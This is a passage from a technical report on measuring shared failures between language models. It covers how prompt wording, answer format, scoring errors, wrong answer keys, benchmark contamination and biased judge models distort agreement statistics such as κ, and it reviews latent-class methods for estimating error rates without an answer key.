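### How much wording matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts: separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats each, the median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

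A prompt format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, and this is the most important finding for shared failure. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points, changing the format made the other win by at least two points about 14% of the time. A single shared prompt can therefore handicap one model, adding failures that have little to do with the other model's, which tends to lower κ.

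Those models are now old, and part of the effect may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The paper gives the range under this second method as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

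Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. This is convincing for total accuracy, but shared failure depends on which individual questions each model gets wrong. They also had people check 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. We calculate from their agreement statistics that two randomly chosen templates would give different verdicts on at most 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA-Diamond. These rates are modest, but they could be large relative to the failures being compared, since two accurate models may fail on only 10% of items.

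Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves and compared 13 models' results question by question. GPT-4o is the clearest example of how an unchanged total can hide changes on individual questions. It got 79.2% of MATH-500 questions right with the original wording, and the same share right by majority over the rewordings. But 9.7% of the questions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in equal numbers. Across the 13 models, the share of questions that switched ranged from 4% to 23% on MATH-500 and from 3% to 18% on GSM8K, which has easier problems.

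If we treat GPT-4o's two records as if they came from two models, their κ is about 0.7, even though the same model answered the same questions. So if model A's record comes from one study and model B's from another that used different wording, κ will probably not be near 1 even if A and B are identical.

The paper's figures for factual questions are harder to use because they count answers as right, wrong or not attempted. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, was right on about 1% of the questions in the factual benchmark SimpleQA, but its outcome changed on 22%. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so an experimenter who counts both as failures would record almost none of these changes.

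Faghih and colleagues attribute the changes to wording because they switched off random sampling. But a served model can give different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Repeating the original wording would show how many verdicts change without any rewording.

Rewordings can also contain mistakes. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing. The rest may have changed the problem, which would make every model fail when graded against the old answer. This seems to have happened on GSM8K, where all 13 models lost between 3 and 6 points on average over the rewordings, but most lost less than 2 points by majority vote, which a single bad rewording can't change. If so, some rewordings created shared failures that the original questions didn't have.

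*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) takes two precautions in a similar test on ARC. The model that rewords a question always comes from a different family than the model that answers it, so no model answers questions written in its own style. If a rewording fails the checks, the test keeps the original question. This avoids faulty rewordings but makes the models look steadier than they are, because some "reworded" questions are unchanged.

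The effect of wording also varies by task. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment on generated programs, the choice of prompt made almost no difference to the overlap. An experimenter can measure this effect on her own task by running both models under several wordings and computing κ twice, once from runs where the models had the same wording and once from runs where their wordings differed. If κ is clearly higher when the wording is the same, the wording is causing some of the shared failures.

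### The same science questions in two formats

The form of the answer can matter even more. Chen took questions from GPQA-Diamond, removed the answer options and asked 18 leading models to reply in their own words. All 18 answered 79 of the questions, and every model failed on ten of these. The all-fail rate β was 12.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 22.0%. In the multiple-choice version of the same 79 questions, the models never all failed on the same question.

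The questions also became harder. Among the 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

Guessing explains much of this. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If 18 models guessed independently, they would all fail on only 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6%, of the questions. A multiple-choice test with many models therefore reveals few of the questions that none of them can answer, unless they all tend to pick the same wrong option. Lucky guesses are much rarer with free responses.

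Guessing also lowers κ for pairs. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60% of questions and have no idea about the other 40%. With free responses, they fail on exactly the same items and κ is 1. With four options, each fails on 30% of the questions and both fail on 22.5%, so κ is 0.64. The models' knowledge overlaps completely in both cases. (Tempting wrong options work in the other direction.)

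Chen concludes that the answer format, rather than the subject, determines whether all models fail together. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain because the multiple-choice result came from a group of 52 models, and adding models to a group can only lower β. A fairer comparison would use the 11 models common to both versions, for which Chen reports accuracy but not β.

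The scoring of free responses adds more uncertainty than the small number of questions does. Five judge models compared each reply with the reference answer and decided by majority, except that no judge scored its own model's replies. Any two judges agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.92. The rule for combining their verdicts still mattered a great deal:

| Judges who must accept a reply | Questions that every model failed | β |
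|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 of 79 | 3.8% |
| A majority | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |
| All | 19 of 79 | 24.1% |

Strict judging makes β too high if the judges reject correct answers written in unfamiliar forms, and lenient judging makes it too low. A person can settle this with little effort by reading the replies to the 19 disputed questions.

Dropping questions was another source of error, and it probably made β too low. Chen started with 130 questions but dropped 51 on which at least one model gave no usable answer, usually because it ran out of room or refused. The models that did answer these questions were right far less often than on the questions Chen kept, so the dropped questions would probably have added some that every model failed.

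For an operator, the right test format is the one her users will use. If they type open questions, she can't rely on a β of zero from a multiple-choice test.

### Scoring errors

In free-response tests, a program often has to extract the answer from a longer reply, and it can make mistakes even on multiple-choice questions. An early version of Chen's scorer looked for the first letter in the reply. Such a program might read a reply that begins "A careful look at the question" as option A. The scorer's accuracy figure for one verbose model, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points, and the average error across all the models was 5 points. Chen had stored the replies, so he could rescore them without rerunning the models.

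An error that affects one model moves different measures in different directions. Suppose that in the running example the scorer also rejects 260 of B's 900 right answers at random. About 12 of these will be on items that A failed, which raises the joint failures from 60 to 72. P(B fails | A fails) then rises from 0.60 to 0.72, which makes B look like a worse backup, but κ falls from 0.56 to 0.18, which makes the models look much more independent.

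If the scorer misreads both models on the same items, κ rises. Limits on reply length can cause these shared errors, because hard questions make many models reason at length. In Chen's free-response test, some models used all 2,048 tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. Scoring these blanks as failures would have created joint failures caused by the limit, so Chen reran the questions with up to 16,384 tokens.

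Conventional scoring can also work well. For mathematics, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as two forms of the same fraction, and its results were about as stable as a judge model's. To check any scorer, a person can read a random sample of the answers it marked wrong for each model. If the share that were actually correct differs between models, or is high on questions where both were marked wrong, κ needs correcting.

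### What a few wrong answer keys do to κ

Suppose two models each fail on 2% of sound items, independently of each other. Another 3% of the items in the test have a wrong key, and the scorer marks both models wrong on all of them. Out of 10,000 items:

| | Sound items | Mislabelled items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Recorded failures of each model | 194 | 300 | 494 |
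| Recorded joint failures | 4 | 300 | 304 |

Each model's recorded failure rate is 4.94%, so we would expect about 24 joint failures by chance, but there were 304. κ is about 0.60, and P(B fails | A fails) is 0.62. These values are slightly higher than in the running example, even though the two models fail independently on every sound item.

If e is the share of mislabelled items, p the failure rate on sound items and P the recorded failure rate, the κ that two independent models would show is

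κ = e × (1 − p) / P, where P = e + (1 − e) × p

When models are accurate, 1 − p is close to 1, so κ is roughly the share of their recorded failures that come from bad keys. This share grows as the models improve. With 3% of items mislabelled:

| Failure rate on sound items | Recorded failure rate | κ of two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 12.7% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 7.9% | 0.36 |
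| 2% | 4.9% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.75 |

Wrong answer keys alone can therefore make better models look more alike. They may partly explain why κ rose with accuracy on the leaderboards Goel and colleagues studied, although having 3% of the keys wrong would have little effect on models that fail at least a fifth of the questions.

A wrong answer key can also make two models appear to differ, which lowers κ. If the key names a tempting wrong option, a model that chooses it gets a point while a model that answers correctly doesn't. Among accurate models, this should be rarer than a joint failure, since both usually give the right answer and are marked wrong.

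To find faulty items, the experimenter can read the items that both models failed. In the example there are 304 of these, 3% of the test, and 300 would turn out to be faulty. She should check the items that only one model failed just as carefully. Otherwise she removes faulty items from one cell of the table and leaves them in the others, which makes κ too low.

### What recent audits found

Three per cent is a low figure compared with what recent audits have found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-task benchmark of software repairs. The company's model o3 had attempted every task 64 times, and engineers examined the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

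- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't require. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for functions that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.
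- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500.

The 82 faulty tasks are a large number compared with the roughly 96 tasks that the best model at the time failed, with a score of 80.9%. If two models with this score both failed all 82 faulty tasks and failed independently on the rest, their κ would be about 0.83. This is an extreme case, since models pass some of the faulty tasks, but it shows that a high κ on this benchmark is poor evidence of a shared weakness.

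OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

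Putting 30% into the formula for κ would be wrong because models pass some of the broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of all tasks and so fail about 144. Even the lower count gives 200 broken tasks, so these models must pass at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks have unclear descriptions that a model can guess its way through. Others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

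Weak tests hide failures by accepting incorrect programs. If they hid a random fifth of the failed items in the running example, each model would have 80 recorded failures, 48 of them shared. The joint failure rate would fall from 6% to 4.8%, while κ would stay at about 0.56. But weak tests probably hide some kinds of failure more often than others. If they mostly let through a mistake that many models make, most of the hidden failures are shared and κ comes out too low. Running the accepted programs against a larger set of tests would show whether this has happened.

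FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and checked it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after people checked the results. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Of the 338 that remain, 295 belong to the base set described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and the other 43 are the most difficult.

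Epoch AI doesn't say how many of these errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, so we can't calculate their effect on κ. If only the answer key changed, anyone with the models' stored answers could score them against both keys and compare the two values of κ. They would have to rerun the models on any problem that was itself changed. Until someone does this, values of κ from the original and corrected versions aren't comparable.

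### Models that have seen the answers

A model may have been trained on test items, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning referred to a release of the software that had introduced a parameter with that name.

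To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways of drawing out details. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

Contamination makes the measured joint failure rate too low for new tasks, because a model rarely fails on an item whose answer it remembers. Its effect on κ depends on which items each model has seen. Suppose two models fail independently on 30% of new items and never fail on items they have seen:

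| Items seen in training | Failure rate | Joint failure | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% | 0 |
| The same half for both models | 15% | 4.5% | 0.18 |
| A different half for each model | 15% | 0% | −0.18 |

When two models have seen the same half of a benchmark, their failures concentrate on the other half and look dependent. When they have seen different halves, they never fail together, and each looks like a perfect backup for the other. The first case is more likely in public benchmarks, because developers collect much the same public text. The second could arise if developers have access to different private material. For example, Epoch AI states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the problems, but it is a reason to compare κ on that part with κ on the rest.

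The most reliable check is to test both models on new items, either unpublished or written after both models were trained, and see whether κ changes. The new items must be about as difficult as the old ones, because difficulty also affects κ.

Rewording the old items takes less work but gives less conclusive evidence. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models did worse on reworded questions, as we would expect if they remembered the originals. The tendency was somewhat stronger for older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data, but this relation was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues found that some failures turned into successes after rewording, which suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. A model that knows a solution well may also still recognise the problem when it is reworded.

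### Nearly solved tests and hand-picked items

As models improve, they make fewer ordinary errors, and more of their remaining failures come from wrong answer keys, missing information and unusual traps, which affect every model. Chen lists this as a limitation and notes that nearly solved benchmarks inflate the correlation between models. In his data, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.46 on a mixture of four nearly solved benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The mixture may explain part of the difference, because combining benchmarks of unequal difficulty also raises the correlation. κ is also unreliable when there are so few failures.

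Keeping only the hard items to avoid saturation can distort the result far more than saturation does. The following table repeats the running example with different ways of choosing items, and the models are the same in every row.

| Items kept | Number | Joint failure | P(B fails given A fails) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| All except 500 that both models got right | 500 | 12% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
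| Those that at least one model failed | 140 | 43% | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Those that A failed | 100 | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Those that B failed | 100 | 60% | 1 | 0 |

If a test maker keeps only the items that at least one of the two models failed, κ becomes strongly negative. B failed every remaining item that A got right, so the models seem to complement each other. If she keeps only the items that A failed, A's results no longer vary and κ is exactly 0, which looks like independence. P(B fails | A fails) stays at 0.60 in both cases because she has kept all of A's failures. It is distorted only in the last row, where she selected the items based on B's failures.

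Selecting items by the results of other models is less harmful, but those models may resemble A more than B. It also gathers faulty items. More than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks selected because o3 struggled with them were faulty. The safest course is to choose items by criteria fixed before anyone has run the models, such as date or subject, or by the results of models that are not used in the rest of the study. An experimenter who is given a filtered test should run both models on a random sample of the rejected items and compute κ with each item weighted by its chance of selection.

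### Tests and models that change

Two models' records are comparable only if the test conditions were the same, and a benchmark's conditions can change while its name stays the same. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A scaffold is the software that lets a model read files, run code and submit a repair. Epoch AI also uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could confirm work on its own computers. If model A's record dates from January and model B's from March, some of the differences between them come from the scaffold. Whether this raises or lowers κ depends on which tasks the old scaffold made impossible, so the only good solution is to run A again with the new scaffold.

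A provider can also replace the model behind a name, or alter its instructions and filters, without announcing it. An update to one model may make its failures more or less similar to the other model's. Its failure rate is not a reliable sign of either change, because gains and losses on different items can cancel out, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions for GPT-4o.

Where a provider offers dated versions of a model, experimenters should use them and record the date. Chen did this for all his models and published whether each one answered each question correctly, so others can repeat the calculations. To repeat the scoring, they would also need the models' replies.

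An operator who depends on a served model can check for changes by running a fixed set of items at intervals. Suppose two runs on the same day give different verdicts on 6% of 500 items, while runs a month apart differ on 12%. Random sampling can't explain the additional 30 items, so something has changed and she should measure the overlap with the backup again. She should keep the items private, because a published set might end up in the next version's training data.

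## Measuring shared failure when there is no agreed right answer

All the measures so far need an accepted right answer for every item. Often there isn't one, for example when two models summarise a meeting or answer a question that no expert has checked. An operator can then see whether the models agree, but not whether they are right.

### What agreement leaves open

Suppose two models answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and agree on 90% of them. On the other 10%, exactly one model is wrong. They could both be wrong on all, some, or none of the questions where they agree, so the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. If the questions allow more than two answers, the models can also both be wrong where they disagree, which raises the upper limit to 100%.

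More answers of the same kind don't narrow this range. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a similar result for a single classifier. No method can work out its error rate in a new setting from labelled examples in the old setting and unlabelled inputs in the new one, because different sets of right answers fit the same data. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that an operator may be unable to tell correlated failure from genuine agreement.

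Knowing the two failure rates would settle the matter for yes-or-no questions. Each disagreement is then a failure of exactly one model, so the disagreement rate d equals p_A + p_B − 2p_AB, and

p_AB = (p_A + p_B − d) / 2

In the running example, each model fails on 10% of items. If the items were yes-or-no questions, the models would disagree on 8% of them, and the formula would give the correct joint failure rate of 6%. Even a rough upper limit on each model's failure rate helps to limit the joint rate. If the models disagree on 10% of items and neither fails on more than 15%, they both fail on at most 10%. But if the estimated failure rate for each model is one percentage point too low, the estimated joint rate is also one point too low, which is a large error when the true joint rate is 2%.

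### Judges that share the error

When there is no answer key, researchers usually use a judge model instead. Chen's five judges had reference answers to compare replies with, but a judge without them has to rely on its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as that of the models it scores.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and to compute CAPA, their similarity measure, for each judge-model pair. The judges then marked the free responses right or wrong without an answer key.

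Models that were more similar to a judge got higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% right, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of the 0.84 correlation reflects ability, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, and all were statistically significant. Similarity therefore explains 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. Some of this may still reflect ability, since multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model answers in its own words.

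An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how the bias can arise. They used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. A model then gains credit for each wrong answer it shares with the judge and loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Here is an example with a judge that is right on 80% of questions:

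| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 11% | 5% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 2% | 11% |
| Judged accuracy | 69% | 84% |

Kim and colleagues found in the leaderboard data that each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and to underrate more accurate ones. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because a judge may recognise a correct answer when it reads one, even if it would have answered differently.

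The same bias hides the errors that matter most for shared failure. In the running example, A and B both fail on 60 of 1,000 items. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on 40 of these, and the judge makes the same mistake and accepts both replies. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects both replies on 30 items that both models got right.

| | True | Recorded by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of each model | 100 | 90 |
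| Joint failures | 60 | 50 |
| κ | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The recorded values look nearly right, but only 20 of the 50 recorded joint failures are real. An engineer who read all 50 would miss all 40 errors the three models share.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge's raw score is generally a biased estimate of accuracy, and that most evaluations report it without a confidence interval. A small set of items with human labels makes a correction possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such a set with a much larger one that has only the judge's labels. If the judge flags a share t of the real failures and a share f of the right answers, its recorded failure rate r is t × p + f × (1 − p), and the true rate is

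p = (r − f) / (t − f)

If t is 0.8, f is 0.05 and the judge flags 14% of the answers, the true failure rate is 0.09/0.75, or 12%.

To correct a joint failure rate, the experimenter has to measure t and f for joint failures. In the example above, the judge catches 60% of A's failures but only a third of the failures that A and B share. Using the 60% figure for joint failures would make the corrected rate too low.

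A correction measured on one model may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the same problem applies to agents, because a judge's error rates can depend on the sequence of steps it reads. The paper recommends correcting only where the labelled items cover the agent being evaluated, and otherwise reporting a range. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of judge and model separately.

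### Predicting which judges will be lenient

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, ask whether seemingly diverse models are independent and can therefore verify one another. Their method requires questions with known answers, which they use to measure dependence between models. They then test whether that dependence predicts how judges behave on other questions.

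Their first measure adjusts for difficulty. For each item, they use the share of other models that failed on it to estimate the probabilities p_A and p_B that A and B fail on an item that hard. The measure is the average over all items of

a × (J − p_A × p_B)

J is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of other models that got the item right. If both models fail on an item that 90% of the others got right, and each had a 10% chance of failing, the item contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.89. If only 20% of the others got it right, and each model had an 80% chance of failing, the joint failure contributes 0.07. A second measure similarly scores models for choosing the same wrong option, adjusting for how popular that option is among the other models.

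This is a better comparison than a chance level that assumes every item is equally hard. But if all the models share a blind spot, the method counts it as item difficulty and removes most of it from the result.

Kuai and colleagues measured dependence among 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, and tested three of the models as judges on 1,000 law and business questions. They counted a judge as too lenient towards a model if the answers it accepted from that model were right less often than the answers it accepted overall. The rank correlation between leniency and dependence was 0.51 for the first measure and 0.52 for the second. On MATH-500, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

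Differences in accuracy may explain part of this. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is right about 97% of the answers it accepts from a model with 90% accuracy, but only 83% of those from a model with 60% accuracy. It would seem more lenient towards the weaker model, although it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates for both. Weaker models also have more failures to share, which can raise the first measure. The MATH-500 result for that measure depends on how much extra weight it gives easy items. Of the six weightings that Kuai and colleagues tried, only the one in their headline result gave a significant correlation.

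Accounting for dependence between the judges barely improved their combined vote. A majority vote of the three judges was right on 84.7% of the test cases. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also accounting for dependence raised it to 88.2%.

### Estimating error rates from votes alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to measure observers' error rates without an answer key. They were concerned with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Their latent-class model treats the right answer as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the observed votes.

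Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is yes for a share π of them. The probability of any pattern of votes v₁, v₂, v₃ is

π × P(v₁ | yes) × P(v₂ | yes) × P(v₃ | yes) + (1 − π) × P(v₁ | no) × P(v₂ | no) × P(v₃ | no)

Three votes can form eight patterns. Their shares must add up to 1, so only seven of the shares are independent. The formula also has seven unknowns: π, plus two error rates for each of the three models, one for each possible right answer. To solve it, the algorithm starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each model's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

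*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that three votes are enough to determine the unknowns, apart from special cases and a possible swap of the two hidden classes. (Assuming that most models do better than chance rules out the swap.)

The number of unknowns equals the number of independent frequencies in the data only because the formula multiplies the models' probabilities within each class. Multiplying them assumes that the models fail independently once we know the right answer, which is what we want to find out. With three models, estimating the unknowns leaves no data to test this assumption.

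The running example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose there are three models, each fails on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and each pair fails together on 6%. Half of the right answers are yes, and the failures follow the same pattern for both answers. The three models then all agree on 88% of questions, and each is the odd one out on 4%. Independent models that each fail on 4.2% of questions would produce exactly the same votes, so this is the solution the method finds:

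| | True | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each model | 10% | 4.2% |
| Joint failure rate of each pair | 6% | 0.17% |
| P(B fails given A fails) | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The estimate fits the data perfectly, but its joint failure rate is too low by a factor of about 34. When the models agree on a wrong answer, the method counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

People who use such methods often justify assuming independence by how the raters work. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that independence may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms based on different principles. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumes it because the three tests detect different substances. But two of those tests detect antibodies, so a patient who produces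 few antibodies could get a false negative from both. The assumption is even harder to defend for language models trained on similar data.

### Why a fourth model doesn't settle it

Four models supply 15 independent quantities for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the fit. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined how well such tests of fit work. They simulated 504,000 data sets for four medical tests, two of which were dependent in patients with the disease, and fitted a latent-class model that assumed independence.

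The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the data sets, depending on the statistic, but they identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged the other two tests, which were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. This is probably because the latent-class model attributes the agreement between the dependent tests to high accuracy, and then underestimates how often the other two tests agree. The median estimate of the dependent tests' sensitivity (the share of diseased patients they detect) was 9 percentage points too high.

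*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a different check, which solves the equations for each trio among four classifiers and treats disagreement between the solutions as a sign of dependence. The paper presents the underlying claim as a conjecture, and the check can miss dependence when all the models overlap equally. In the running example, if a fourth model overlaps with the other three as much as they overlap with one another, every trio gives the same wrong failure rate of 4.2%.

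Even a test of all four models' votes together might not reveal the problem. If the overlap comes from a common shock, a set of questions on which every model fails, all four models agree on 84.34% of questions. The solution that assumes independence predicts 84.32%, a difference of only two questions in 10,000.

### Methods that allow dependence

Later methods relax the assumption of independence, but each replaces it with another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a number for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. These numbers may be the same whatever the right answer is, or differ between the two answers. With more judges, the data supply enough quantities to estimate them:

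| Judges | Quantities in the data | Unknowns if votes are independent | Unknowns with one set of pair effects | Unknowns with a set for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

A unique solution requires at least as many quantities as unknowns, but having that many doesn't guarantee one. The method also assumes that pair effects account for all the dependence. An effect specific to groups of three or more would violate this assumption.

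Balasubramanian and colleagues show that ignoring dependence can lead to a confident wrong verdict even if we know each judge's accuracy exactly. They also consider an extreme case in which every judge votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, so a single vote gives no information, but the judges tend to vote together when the right answer is yes. They prove that a method that assumes independence gains nothing from these votes, while one that uses the pattern becomes almost perfectly accurate as the number of judges grows. In tests with six language models as judges of relevance, toxicity and summaries, methods that allowed for dependence did better than the classical ones.

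Other methods assume something about which raters depend on each other:

- *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows dependence within groups of classifiers but assumes that the groups are independent given the right answer. If all language models form one group, the method has nothing independent to compare them with.
- *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) tries to discover the dependent pairs from the votes. Its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including that the votes give a better estimate of the dependencies with each source than without it.
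- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with repeated judgments that are correlated. Under one condition it needs no human labels, but it acknowledges that this makes it more vulnerable if its statistical assumptions are wrong.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes use biology to choose which pairs of tests to model as dependent, such as two HIV tests that respond to closely related antibodies. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that including the correct pairs improved estimates substantially. When they included every pair and statistically shrank the effects of the unimportant ones, the results were reasonable if dependence occurred only among diseased patients. With more complex dependence, the calculation often failed to converge. Nobody has comparable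 knowledge of which language models should fail together on which questions.

If the models' weights are public, researchers can test whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) did this reliably for models with the Llama 2 architecture. But under its definition, two models are independent if they started from different random weights, even if developers trained both on the same data or trained one on the other's outputs, which could easily make them fail together.

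### Similar text and shared failure

For stories, advice and other open-ended text, researchers often measure how similar the responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 real requests that have many acceptable answers, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

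Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They report that responses paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but note in the current version of the paper that this isn't a matched baseline. When asked for a motto for a social media page, two Qwen models gave exactly the same one. The researchers warn that combining models may therefore add little variety.

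For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses from 43 of the original models to compare pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a subject, format and style. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models do converge, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

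It is also unclear whether people's answers would vary more than the models' do. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, which is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't measure shared failure. Two good summaries of one article should resemble each other, while two travel plans with different hotels and sights can make the same mistake, such as relying on a mountain road that closes in winter. Similarity scores can also miss small differences that matter, since instructions to take 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug would probably get very similar embeddings.

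Measuring similarity is still useful for someone who wants a range of ideas. If two models nearly always suggest the same plan, the second adds little even when the plan is good. The result depends on the prompt, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify.

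### Auditing the agreements

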